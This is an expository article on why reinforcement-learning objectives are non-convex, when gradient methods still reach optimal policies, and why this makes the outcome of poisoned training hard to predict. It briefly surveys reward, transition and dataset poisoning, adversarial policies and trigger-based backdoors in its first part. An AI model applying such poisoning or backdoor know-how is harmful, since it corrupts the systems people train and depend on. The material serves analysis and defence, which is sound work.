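# Non-convexity and local optima in reinforcement learning, and the difficulty of predicting training under attack

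## Reinforcement learning as optimisation, and what an attack on training changes

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check.

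Most of these methods repeatedly estimate which small change to the current behaviour would increase reward, then make that change. They can get stuck at behaviour that no small change improves, even though much better behaviour exists, and where they get stuck can depend on where they started. Attackers and defenders of a training process both need to predict what a tampered run will produce, and knowing the best possible behaviour under the tampered conditions may not be enough to do that.

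### States, rewards and the objective

The standard model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that state $s'$ comes next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its adjustable parameters $\theta$ may be a short table of numbers or the billions of weights in a neural network.

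Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The discounted return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ below 1 the sum stays finite even if the task never ends, and early rewards count for more than late ones. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

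The objective, $J(\theta)$, is the expected return of the policy with parameters $\theta$, averaged over starting states, the policy's random choices and the randomness of the environment. Training is a search for a $\theta$ that makes $J$ large. For a fixed MDP, $J$ depends only on $\theta$. An attacker who alters the rewards or the transition probabilities therefore changes the function being optimised.

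### Two families of method

Policy-gradient methods climb $J$ directly. They compute the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space along which $J$ rises fastest, and take a small step that way. The obvious obstacle is that the return depends on the environment, whose transition probabilities the learner usually does not know. The policy gradient theorem removes the obstacle:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \,\right]$$

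Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the Q-value, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The weighting $\rho$ is how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. By the theorem, a gradient step pushes up the probability of every action the policy takes, with a harder push for actions that lead to higher returns, and averages these pushes over the states the policy visits. Since probabilities must sum to one, actions with poor returns lose probability to the others.

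The transition probabilities drop out of the gradient because the probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. The learner can estimate the rest of the gradient by acting and recording what happens. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, plays an episode, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and adjusts $\theta$ accordingly. Its estimates are correct on average but very noisy. Practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, typically the average value of the state, so that an action gains probability only if it did better than usual. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular descendant, also limits how far each round of updates can move the action probabilities.

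Value-based methods take a less direct route. They learn the Q-values of the best policy, written $Q^*$, and then act greedily, which means choosing in each state the action with the highest Q-value. What makes $Q^*$ learnable is the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Q-learning turns this equation into an update. After each step, the learner moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ part or all of the way towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.

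Murphy works through an example with a corridor of three squares and an exit at each end. Leaving by the right-hand exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. All estimates start at zero, and each update replaces the old estimate with its target. In each of three episodes, the agent starts on square 1 and walks straight to the right-hand exit. The first episode sets the value of "right" on square 3 to 1. The second sets its value on square 2 to $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the third sets its value on square 1 to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the reward reaches the estimates one square further back in each episode.

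The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015 replaced the table of Q-values with a neural network and learned to play Atari games from screen images. Q-learning computes the target for each update from the same estimates that the update changes, a practice called bootstrapping. Murphy points out that the resulting rule is not gradient descent on any objective. Hill climbing therefore describes policy-gradient methods much better than Q-learning, which settles, if it converges, at a fixed point, a set of estimates that the update leaves unchanged. Murphy also notes that policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning with an approximate value function, such as DQN's network, can diverge.

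### Convexity, and life without it

Optimisation theory usually speaks of minimising a cost, so it helps to think for a moment of valleys instead of hills. A function of one variable is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A bowl has this shape. In symbols, for all $x$ and $y$ and every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$F(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \le \lambda F(x) + (1-\lambda) F(y).$$

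Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains why this property is valuable. Every tangent to a smooth convex curve lies on or below the whole curve. If the tangent at some point is flat, no other point on the curve can be lower, so the slope at that one point is enough to show that it is a global minimum. A reinforcement learner maximises reward, so its easy case is a single dome instead of a bowl. When researchers call the reinforcement-learning objective non-convex, they mean that $-J$ is not bowl-shaped.

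Without convexity, a zero gradient does not guarantee that a parameter setting is the best one. A stationary point is any setting where the gradient is zero, so no small change gives a first-order improvement. It may be the best setting, but it may also be a saddle point, where the function rises in some directions and falls in others, as $x^2 - y^2$ does at the origin. Or it may be a local optimum, which is at least as good as every nearby setting but is suboptimal if a better one exists further away.

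Gradient descent can reach different solutions from different starting points. For example, the cost $f(x) = x^4 - 2x^2 + 0.3x$ has a deep valley near $x = -1.04$, where the cost is about $-1.31$, and a shallower one near $x = 0.96$, where it is about $-0.71$. A ridge separates them at roughly $x = 0.075$. Gradient descent with small steps ends in the deep valley if it starts at 0.07 and in the shallow one if it starts at 0.08. The set of starting points that lead to the same end is that end's basin of attraction, and the ridge is the border between the two basins. Training a neural network is more complicated, and Zhao lists the starting point, step size and random noise as things that can decide which solution a run reaches.

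A non-convex problem does not necessarily have bad local optima. Some reinforcement-learning problems have a property called gradient domination, under which every stationary point is globally optimal.

### A learner that makes its own data

Ordinary supervised training, such as teaching a network to label photographs, draws its examples from a fixed collection that the network's predictions do not change. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has no fixed collection, because its own policy determines which states it reaches and therefore which rewards it observes. Zhao gives this as the reason results about supervised learning do not automatically apply to reinforcement learning.

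The policy gradient theorem contains the same dependence. It averages over the states that the current policy visits, so a state the policy almost never reaches contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however large the reward there. A policy that drifts away from part of the environment by chance early in training can therefore stop collecting the data it needs to return. The usual remedy is exploration, which means deliberately trying actions that look inferior. Offline reinforcement learning is an exception to this dependence, because the learner trains on recorded experience and does not act for itself until training is over.

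### What an attacker can touch

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for an attack: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. They also distinguish attacks during training from attacks on a deployed system. This distinction matters most for predicting where training ends.

Attacks during training are called poisoning. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a typical reward-poisoning attacker, who sees each state, action and true reward and passes the learner an altered reward. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy, and they measure the attack's size as the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. Their practical example is training on an untrusted simulator. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026)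 lists other attacks from the literature, including replacing the agent's action before it takes effect and manipulating the transition probabilities.

An attacker can also tamper with stored data. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a malicious contributor to an openly shared dataset who alters a small part of it so that policies trained on it earn as little reward as possible. The contributor keeps each change small to avoid notice.

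An attack on a finished policy does not change its parameters. The attacker might distort what the policy observes, for instance by adding faint noise to a camera image. In a game, the attacker can play in an unexpected way. An adversarial policy is trained to do this against a fixed victim, and *TrojanTO* (2025) cites the best-known success, the defeat of a superhuman Go program. Local optima no longer affect the victim's training, which is over. They can still affect the attacker, whose search for a winning strategy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem and can get stuck in one.

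Backdoor attacks involve both training and test time. The attacker plants a behaviour by poisoning during training, and it appears only later, when a particular trigger is present. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) therefore lists them separately from training-time and test-time attacks.

| What the attacker alters | Usual timing | What changes as a result |
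|---|---|---|
| Rewards | During training | The score of each policy, and so $J$ |
| Transitions | During training | The states each policy leads to, and so $J$ |
| Actions, before they take effect | During training | The link between the learner's choice and its consequences |
| Stored data | Before training | The evidence behind the learner's estimates; the real task stays the same |
| Observations | Mostly after training | The input to a fixed policy |
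| An opponent's behaviour | After training | The situations a fixed policy meets |

A defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. Zhao points out, for example, that training an image classifier on distorted inputs can make it more robust to small distortions while leaving a backdoor in the training set undetected.

### From the changed objective to the trained policy

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count a reward-poisoning attack as successful when the target policy is optimal, under the altered rewards, in every state the learner can reach. This condition only concerns which policy is best, so to predict what the learner will do, they assume a "no-regret" learner, one whose average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. Neural-network training usually has no such guarantee.

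The corridor shows that the two questions can have different answers. If an attacker adds a reward of 0.5 at the left-hand exit, the best policy does not change, since going right from square 1 is still worth 0.81. But a learner that starts on square 1, never explores, and happens to try "left" first will record 0.5 for left against 0 for right, and will always go left from then on. If the attacker raises the added reward to 5, "left" becomes the best action on every square. Yet a learner that has already made its three walks to the right has recorded 0.81 for right against 0 for left, so it never finds the added reward. The weaker attack succeeds where the stronger one fails because the two learners happened to try different actions first. With enough exploration, both would find the best policy. Murphy notes that Q-learning with a table converges to the true optimal values if the learner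 keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step size suitably. The attacker could then work out the result in advance.

Exploration of this sort does not help when the cost has two valleys. Suppose an attack flips the sign of the last term in the earlier cost, from $+0.3x$ to $-0.3x$. The deeper valley is now on the right, so the best setting moves from about $-1.04$ to about $1.04$. Yet gradient descent from $x = -0.5$ ends in the left-hand valley both before and after the attack, and from $x = 0.5$ it ends in the right-hand one both times. The attack changes which valley a run ends in only if the run starts between $-0.075$ and $0.075$. Real policies have far more parameters than this curve, and their landscapes may be easier or much harder to optimise. It remains unclear whether someone who knows exactly how an attack changes the objective can also predict where training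 will end.

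## Why the policy objective is not convex, and when that does no harm

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the expected return is a sum of products, one for each path an episode can take. These products make the expected return curve in different ways in different directions. If it only added probabilities, it would be linear and easy to maximise.

### An example with two choices

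Take an episode with two states. In the first, the right action leads to the second state and the wrong action ends the episode. In the second, the right action pays 1 and the wrong one pays nothing. A policy that picks the right action with probability $p_1$ in the first state and $p_2$ in the second has, without discounting, the objective

$$J(p_1,p_2) = p_1 p_2.$$

$J$ is neither concave (dome-shaped) nor convex (bowl-shaped). If it were concave, its value halfway between two policies would be at least the average of its values at those policies. The policies $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ score 0 and 1, which average 0.5, but their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ scores only 0.25. If $J$ were convex, the midpoint would score at most the average, but $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both score 0 and have the same midpoint, which scores 0.25.

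The gradient of $J$ is $(p_2, p_1)$, which vanishes at $(0,0)$ because getting one choice right gives no return while the other is always wrong. A run that starts exactly there never moves, even though no policy has a lower return. This stationary point is not a local optimum, since raising both probabilities together increases the return. A run that starts at $(0.01, 0)$ escapes, slowly at first.

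Suppose a fraction $q$ of training episodes start in the second state. The objective becomes $(1-q)p_1p_2 + q\,p_2$, and its slope in $p_2$ is $(1-q)p_1 + q$, which is never less than $q$. Gradient ascent therefore raises $p_2$ to 1. Once $p_2$ is above zero, the objective also increases with $p_1$, so the only stationary point is the best policy, $(1,1)$. With $q = 0.1$, the midpoint between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ scores 0.275, below the endpoints' average of 0.5, so the objective is still not concave, but this no longer does any harm.

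With a single choice there is nothing to multiply, and the return is linear in the action probabilities. Most practitioners do not adjust probabilities directly, however. They give each action a score $\theta(s,a)$ and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta(s,a')}}.$$

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the objective can be non-concave in these scores even when there is only one state. If two actions pay 1 and 0, the return is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores, and it flattens at both ends.

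### Gradient domination

The two-choice problem is safe because of gradient domination, which means that the size of the gradient limits how much worse the current policy can be than the best one. This property holds for any finite MDP if the policy is tabular, with a separate, freely adjustable set of action probabilities for each state, and training starts episodes in enough different states.

Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ for that of the best policy. Training draws its starting states from a distribution $\mu$ and climbs $J_\mu$, the average of $V^\pi$ over those starts. The policy's performance is then measured from a state $s_0$. The inequality is

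$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \;\le\; \frac{D}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{\pi'} \big\langle \nabla J_\mu(\pi),\, \pi' - \pi \big\rangle, \qquad D = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The maximum on the right is the steepest first-order improvement available by moving towards any other policy, and it is zero at a stationary point. $d^*(s)$ is the share of discounted time that an optimal policy starting from $s_0$ spends in state $s$. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) call $D$ the distribution mismatch coefficient in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. $D$ is large when an optimal policy passes through states that training seldom starts in, and infinite when training never starts in one of them.

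The two-choice example has no discounting, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the formula drops out. The best policy visits each state once, so with $q = 0.1$ the mismatch is $1/0.1 = 10$. At $(0,0)$ the steepest available improvement is 0.1, and $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ is exactly the gap between the worst policy and the best. If only one episode in a thousand starts in the second state, the slope shrinks to 0.001 and the mismatch grows to 1,000. With $q = 0$ the mismatch is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee, as it should, because $(0,0)$ is then stationary.

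The proof uses policy improvement, the step in classical dynamic programming that switches to acting greedily on the current policy's Q-values. The available gain in state $s$ is the amount by which the greedy action's Q-value exceeds $V^\pi(s)$. If the policy is not optimal, this gain is positive in at least one state.

1. The gap to the best policy is at most the sum of the available gains, weighted by how much time the *best* policy spends in each state.
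2. By the policy gradient theorem, the slope towards the improved policy is the sum of the same gains, weighted by how much time the *current* policy spends in each state.
3. The current policy spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ of its discounted time in state $s$, because it sometimes starts there. The two sets of weights therefore differ by a factor of at most $D/(1-\gamma)$.

A tabular policy with zero slope in every direction cannot be improved in any state that $\mu$ covers, so it is optimal if $\mu$ covers the states that matter. This holds for any rewards. If an attacker alters the rewards of a tabular problem consistently for the whole run, the altered problem is still an MDP, and exact gradient ascent with full coverage still approaches its best policy. The attacker can slow training, however, because the new best policy may pass through states where training rarely starts,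 which makes $D$ larger.

### How long the guarantee takes to work

Training can be slow even when there are no bad stationary points. Agarwal and colleagues bounded the number of steps several methods need to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, given $n$ states, $k$ actions and exact gradients. For plain softmax, they proved only that the method eventually converges to the best return, and Mei and colleagues later proved how fast.

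| Method, for tabular policies | Steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the probabilities | On the order of $D^2 n k / ((1-\gamma)^6 \varepsilon^2)$ |
| Softmax gradient ascent | On the order of $1/\varepsilon$, times a constant that depends on the problem and the starting policy |
| Softmax with a penalty on near-zero probabilities | On the order of $D^2 n^2 k^2 / ((1-\gamma)^6 \varepsilon^2)$ |
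| Natural policy gradient | At most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ |

These are upper bounds, and some are enormous. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ alone is $10^{12}$. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that methods using only the ordinary gradient cannot avoid a dependence on the mismatch, even with exact gradients.

The constant in the softmax row hides a good deal. For a one-state problem with best action $a^*$, Mei and colleagues proved that

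$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\| \;\ge\; \pi_\theta(a^*)\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big).$$

This is gradient domination with a multiplier that shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to take the best action. In their example, three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the policy takes the first with probability $2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the policy's expected return is 0.98 below the best possible, but the gradient's norm is only about 0.024. The gradient never reaches zero and the run eventually finds the best action, but someone who stopped it early could easily think it was stuck in a local optimum.

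The starting policy matters for the same reason. Mei and colleagues compare two starts on a problem whose three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The first start gives these actions probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and the second gives them 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Softmax updates are proportional to an action's current probability, so from the second start the score of the second-best action initially rises more than four times as fast as that of the best one. Both runs reach the same policy, but they take very different paths. The guarantee is much simpler for a uniform start over $K$ actions, where the gap from the optimal expected reward is at most $5K^2/t$ after $t$ steps.

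Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that the delay can be exponential in problems with many states. In *Structure Matters*, Klein, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a variant whose convergence time grows only polynomially in $1/(1-\gamma)$. Mei and colleagues also analysed entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for random action choice. With the bonus, the error shrinks by a constant proportion at each step, but the policy converges to the best one for the modified objective, which differs slightly from the best one for the original.

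The natural policy gradient avoids the mismatch factor $D$. It multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. A state the policy hardly ever visits gets as large a correction as any other. But the method then needs accurate Q-values in those states too. When Agarwal and colleagues extended the analysis to approximate Q-values, $D$ reappeared as a multiplier on the approximation error.

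### Guarantees for smaller families of policies

Most problems have too many states for a table with a row for each, so it matters how much of the tabular argument carries over to smaller families of policies. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, found conditions under which every stationary point is still optimal. They work with costs instead of rewards, which changes only the signs.

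The first condition, closure under policy improvement, requires that applying the improvement step to any policy in the family gives another policy in the family. The second requires that the one-period problem, choosing parameters for the next action while the old policy takes over afterwards, has no suboptimal stationary points. With some smoothness, and starting states that cover every state an optimal policy visits, these two conditions are enough to rule out suboptimal stationary points in the full objective. If the one-period problem is also gradient dominated, so is the full objective, though the guarantee is weaker by a coverage factor much like $D/(1-\gamma)$.

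A family can contain the best policy and still fail the closure condition. Bhandari and Russo give a two-state problem in which gradient descent on such a family gets stuck. Closure is still far weaker than allowing every policy. For example, they show that it holds for threshold rules in a problem of deciding when to stop.

The best-known example is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ are vectors. For a vehicle, the state could be its position and speed, and the action the force on it. The state evolves as $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$, and each step adds a penalty $a_t^\top R a_t + s_t^\top C s_t$ for large actions and for states far from zero. The policy is linear, $a_t = \theta s_t$, so $s_t = (A+B\theta)^t s_0$. Multiplication along the path again makes the objective non-convex, because $\theta$ enters the total penalty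 through every power of $A + B\theta$.

Maryam Fazel and colleagues nevertheless proved in 2018, as Bhandari and Russo recount, that policy gradient methods reach the best linear policy. Bhandari and Russo explain the result through their two conditions. If a linear policy will be followed afterwards, the total cost is a convex quadratic function of the next action, and the action that minimizes it is a linear function of the state. Improving a linear policy therefore gives another linear policy, and the one-period problem is convex. The guarantee requires a stable starting policy, meaning one whose discounted cost stays finite, and starting states that vary in every direction.

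For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, Bhandari and Russo can drop closure if the policy has separate parameters for each time step. The family then only has to contain an optimal policy, and a condition like the one on the one-period problem has to hold when later actions are optimal. Training must also be able to start mid-episode, in any state that some policy in the family might reach. This result rules out bad stationary points but doesn't give a convergence rate.

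Chen, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Landscape of Policy Optimization for Finite Horizon MDPs*, obtained a rate from three conditions:

- The gradients are bounded, by a constant $G$.
- At each step, if all later actions are optimal, the problem of choosing that step's parameters is gradient dominated, with a constant $\mu_Q$.
- Replacing the parameters of a later step by optimal ones changes the gradient for an earlier step by at most $M$ times the loss that the later step was causing.

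With $\ell(\theta)$ for the expected cost and $T$ for the number of steps, it follows that

$$\ell(\theta) - \ell^* \;\le\; \frac{e\,M^2 G^2 T^2}{2\mu_Q^3}\, \|\nabla \ell(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $e \approx 2.718$ and, at the edge of the allowed parameters, the gradient is adjusted for directions that are not available. The third condition limits how far mistakes late in an episode can distort the learning signal for earlier decisions. If ordinary smoothness takes its place, Chen and colleagues' analysis still works, but the constant grows exponentially with $T$. They verified all three conditions for the linear-quadratic regulator, for tabular problems with entropy regularisation, and for two business problems, managing an inventory and managing a cash balance. In each, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the length of the episode.

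Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, did the same for the natural policy gradient, on which PPO is based. For tabular policies, rewards between 0 and 1, a uniform start and a large enough step size, the gap to the best total reward after $t$ updates is at most $2H^2/t$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With ten-step episodes, the policy would need at most 200 updates to come within 1 point of the best total, out of a possible 10. They assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities and can compute every Q-value exactly.

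### Policies above a given return form one connected set

Gradient domination describes the slope of the objective at each point. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, studied the objective's overall shape. They proved that the set of tabular policies with a return of at least $\lambda$ is connected, for any $\lambda$ and any rewards. Any policy in the set can therefore be changed gradually into any other without its return falling below $\lambda$. The theorem concerns the average reward per step and assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state. They note that it extends to discounted returns.

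The proof constructs a path between any two policies. Simply averaging their action probabilities does not work, as a small change to the two-choice example shows. Let the wrong action in the first state pay 0.5 instead of nothing, so that $J = p_1p_2 + 0.5(1-p_1)$. The policies $(0,0)$ and $(1, 0.5)$ both score 0.5, but their average, $(0.5, 0.25)$, scores 0.375. Zeng and colleagues weight each policy's choice in a state by how often that policy visits the state:

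$$\pi_\alpha(a|s) = \frac{\alpha\, w_1(s)\,\pi_1(a|s) + (1-\alpha)\, w_2(s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}{\alpha\, w_1(s) + (1-\alpha)\, w_2(s)},$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the visiting frequencies and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. In the example, $(0,0)$ never reaches the second state, so its choice there gets no weight. The halfway policy is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which scores 0.5. The return is linear in how often each state and action occur, and this path blends those frequencies in a straight line. The return along it is therefore always a weighted average of the returns at the two ends, and never falls below the lower one.

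Connectedness rules out an isolated suboptimal peak, one from which every path leads down, because such a peak would be disconnected from the better policies in the set of policies that score at least as high. Gradient ascent can still get stuck. In the modified example, if all episodes start in the first state, any policy with $p_1 = 0$ and $p_2$ below 0.5 is a suboptimal local optimum. It scores 0.5, and entering the second state more often would lower the return. Raising $p_2$ above 0.5 while $p_1$ stays at 0, and only then raising $p_1$, leads to a better policy without ever lowering the return. But the return does not change with $p_2$ while $p_1$ is 0, so the gradient with respect to $p_2$ is zero. (Some policies here never reach the second state, so the example lies outside the theorem's assumptions, although its sets are connected.) If some episodes start in the second state, raising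 $p_2$ increases the return, and these policies are no longer local optima.

Neither property implies the other, and Zeng and colleagues give a function for each direction. The first is shaped like a volcano:

$$g(x,y) = -(x^2+y^2)^2 + 4(x^2+y^2).$$

The first function's highest points, at height 4, form the ring $x^2 + y^2 = 2$. The set of points above any given height is a disc or a ring, so it is connected, but the centre of the ring is a stationary point at height 0. The second function, defined on a rectangle, has two equally high peaks near $(3.05, -1.12)$ and $(-3.05, -1.12)$. Its gradient is zero nowhere else, but the set of points above a height just below the peaks is disconnected.

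In the second example, an ascent method confined to the rectangle could also stop on its edge at $(0,-2)$, where the gradient points out of the rectangle. A function defined on the whole plane avoids this problem. For example, $-(x^2-1)^2 - (x^2y - x - 1)^2$ has exactly two stationary points, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,0)$, and both are global maxima. So even without bad stationary points, two runs can end at different policies. These policies will have the same return but may behave differently, which could matter to an attacker who wants one particular policy.

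Zeng and colleagues extended the theorem to a class of neural networks and used the result to derive a minimax equality for learners that defend against altered rewards. The first layer of such a network needs at least twice as many units as the problem has states, and each later layer must be narrower than the one before. The activation function must be strictly increasing or decreasing and take every real value. Leaky ReLU meets this condition, but ordinary ReLU does not. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{47}$ different texts of ten tokens, and each is a separate state, so no real network comes close to the required width.

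### What real training leaves out

Width is one symptom of a more general problem. Practical networks have far fewer parameters than their tasks have states, so a change that improves the policy in one state also changes it in others, and closure under policy improvement usually fails. Bhandari and Russo show that if closure nearly holds, meaning that some policy in the family comes close to each improvement step, every stationary point is close to optimal. Nobody knows how close a large network comes to these steps on a complicated task.

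Coverage of the starting states is just as hard to achieve. A simulator may allow restarts from anywhere, but a robot usually begins in much the same position, and a language model begins at the prompt rather than halfway through a correct proof. For the robot and the language model, $\mu$ gives no weight to most of the states that good behaviour passes through, so $D$ is infinite. The policy may still reach those states by chance, and then the gradient there is small but not zero.

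Most of these theorems also assume exact gradients, but training estimates them from a limited number of episodes. Bhandari and Russo consider this the lesser difficulty, because a noisy method with suitably decreasing step sizes usually reaches the same limit as an exact one. Chen and colleagues' sample bounds already allow for noise. But practitioners rarely use such step sizes for long enough to reach the limit, so noise can still affect where a run of ordinary length ends.

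Finally, the tabular results assume that the policy can distinguish all the states. In practice, two situations that call for different actions may look identical, for example when an obstacle blocks a camera's view. Zeng and colleagues cite a result of Fatkhullin and Polyak for the linear-quadratic regulator. The policies that keep the cost below a given level form one connected set when the controller observes the whole state, but this set can break into separate pieces when the controller observes only part of the state.

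## Where suboptimal local optima come from

There are no suboptimal local optima when a policy can choose freely in every state and trains from enough different starting states. When its choices are restricted, they appear even in tiny problems. Bhandari and Russo devised the best-known example, which has two states and one adjustable number. DeWeese and Qu (2026) used it in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* to determine what the gradient omits.

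### A policy that cannot tell two states apart

An agent is on the left or on the right, and at each step it chooses which side to be on next. Changing sides costs 2, staying on the left costs 1, and staying on the right is free. The policy chooses the right with the same probability $\theta$ from either side. The goal is to minimise the total discounted cost.

If the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 1/2, the best policy is to always go right. Starting from the left, this incurs a single penalty of 2, while staying on the left forever incurs a total discounted penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than 2. Setting $\theta = 1$ gives this policy, so the restriction does not rule it out.

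DeWeese and Qu take $\gamma = 0.8$ and start the agent on the left 60% of the time. A step from the left costs $(1-\theta)\cdot 1 + \theta \cdot 2 = 1+\theta$ on average, and a step from the right costs $2(1-\theta)$. The expected cost of the first step is therefore

$$0.6(1+\theta) + 0.4 \cdot 2(1-\theta) = 1.4 - 0.2\theta.$$

From the second step onwards, the agent is on the right with probability $\theta$ wherever it began, because that was its chance of going right on the step before. Each later step costs

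$$(1-\theta)(1+\theta) + \theta\cdot 2(1-\theta) = 1 + 2\theta - 3\theta^2.$$

The discount weights of the later steps, $0.8 + 0.64 + \cdots$, add up to 4, so the total is

$$J(\theta) = 5.4 + 7.8\theta - 12\theta^2.$$

This is an upside-down parabola with its peak at $\theta = 0.325$. Gradient descent from any start below the peak goes to $\theta = 0$, where the cost is 5.4, and from any start above it goes to $\theta = 1$, where the cost is 1.2. A policy that starts by going right 30% of the time therefore learns never to go right, and its final cost is 4.5 times the minimum.

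More varied starting states, which rescue tabular policies, do not help here. If the agent starts on the left with probability $w$, the slope at $\theta = 0$ is

$$3w - 2 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is positive for every $w$ if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. So whenever going right is the best policy, never going right is a local optimum, whatever the mix of starting states.

The example fails Bhandari and Russo's closure condition. Suppose the agent currently always goes left. When the agent is on the right, staying there for one step before going left lowers the total cost from 6 to 4.8. When it is on the left, going right for one step raises the total cost from 5 to 6.8. The improvement step would therefore produce the policy "stay where you are", and a further improvement step would produce "always go right". But no value of $\theta$ produces "stay where you are", so the usual sequence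 of improvement steps to the best policy includes a policy outside the family.

The gradient combines the two effects. The always-left policy spends nearly all its time on the left, so the harm there gets a weight of 4.6 and the benefit on the right only 0.4. The slope is $4.6 \times 1.8 - 0.4 \times 1.2 = 7.8$, which matches the formula for $J$.

### The gradient only credits single deviations

DeWeese and Qu call the policy gradient myopic. Suppose the always-left policy starts going right with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. The policy makes each choice independently, so the chance of $m$ particular right moves is at most $\varepsilon^m$. The slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ depends only on terms proportional to $\varepsilon$, so outcomes that need two or more right moves do not affect it. In effect, the gradient measures only the effect of deviating once from the current policy and then returning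 to it.

In this problem, a single deviation is misleading. The table shows how much reward the agent loses, compared with staying on the left, if it makes several right moves in a row and then goes back.

| Right moves in a row | Extra cost of the trip | Order of its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | $\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | 0.84 | $\varepsilon^2$ |
| 3 | 0.07 | $\varepsilon^3$ |
| 4 | −0.54 | $\varepsilon^4$ |

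A trip of four moves saves money, but near $\varepsilon = 0$ it is far too rare to affect the slope.

Tabular policies avoid this problem because they can adopt a worthwhile single deviation in one state without changing anything else.

### Holding a choice for several steps

The remedy that DeWeese and Qu propose is to make the random choices less independent. The learner draws a complete deterministic policy, such as "always right", follows it for $k$ steps, and then draws again. The objects being trained are the probabilities $\tilde\pi$ of drawing each deterministic policy. The gradient keeps its familiar form:

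$$\nabla J^{k} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^{k}(s,\pi_{\text{det}})\,\nabla \log \tilde\pi(\pi_{\text{det}})\,\right].$$

Here $Q^k(s,\pi_{\text{det}})$ is the expected cost of following $\pi_{\text{det}}$ for $k$ steps from state $s$ and then returning to random draws. The average is over the states where draws happen and the policies drawn. With $k=1$ this is the ordinary policy gradient. In the two-state problem, $\theta$ becomes the probability of drawing "always right", and the objective changes with $k$ as follows.

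| $k$ | Expected cost | Where descent ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.4 + 7.8\theta - 12\theta^2$ | At 0 from starts below 0.325, otherwise at 1 |
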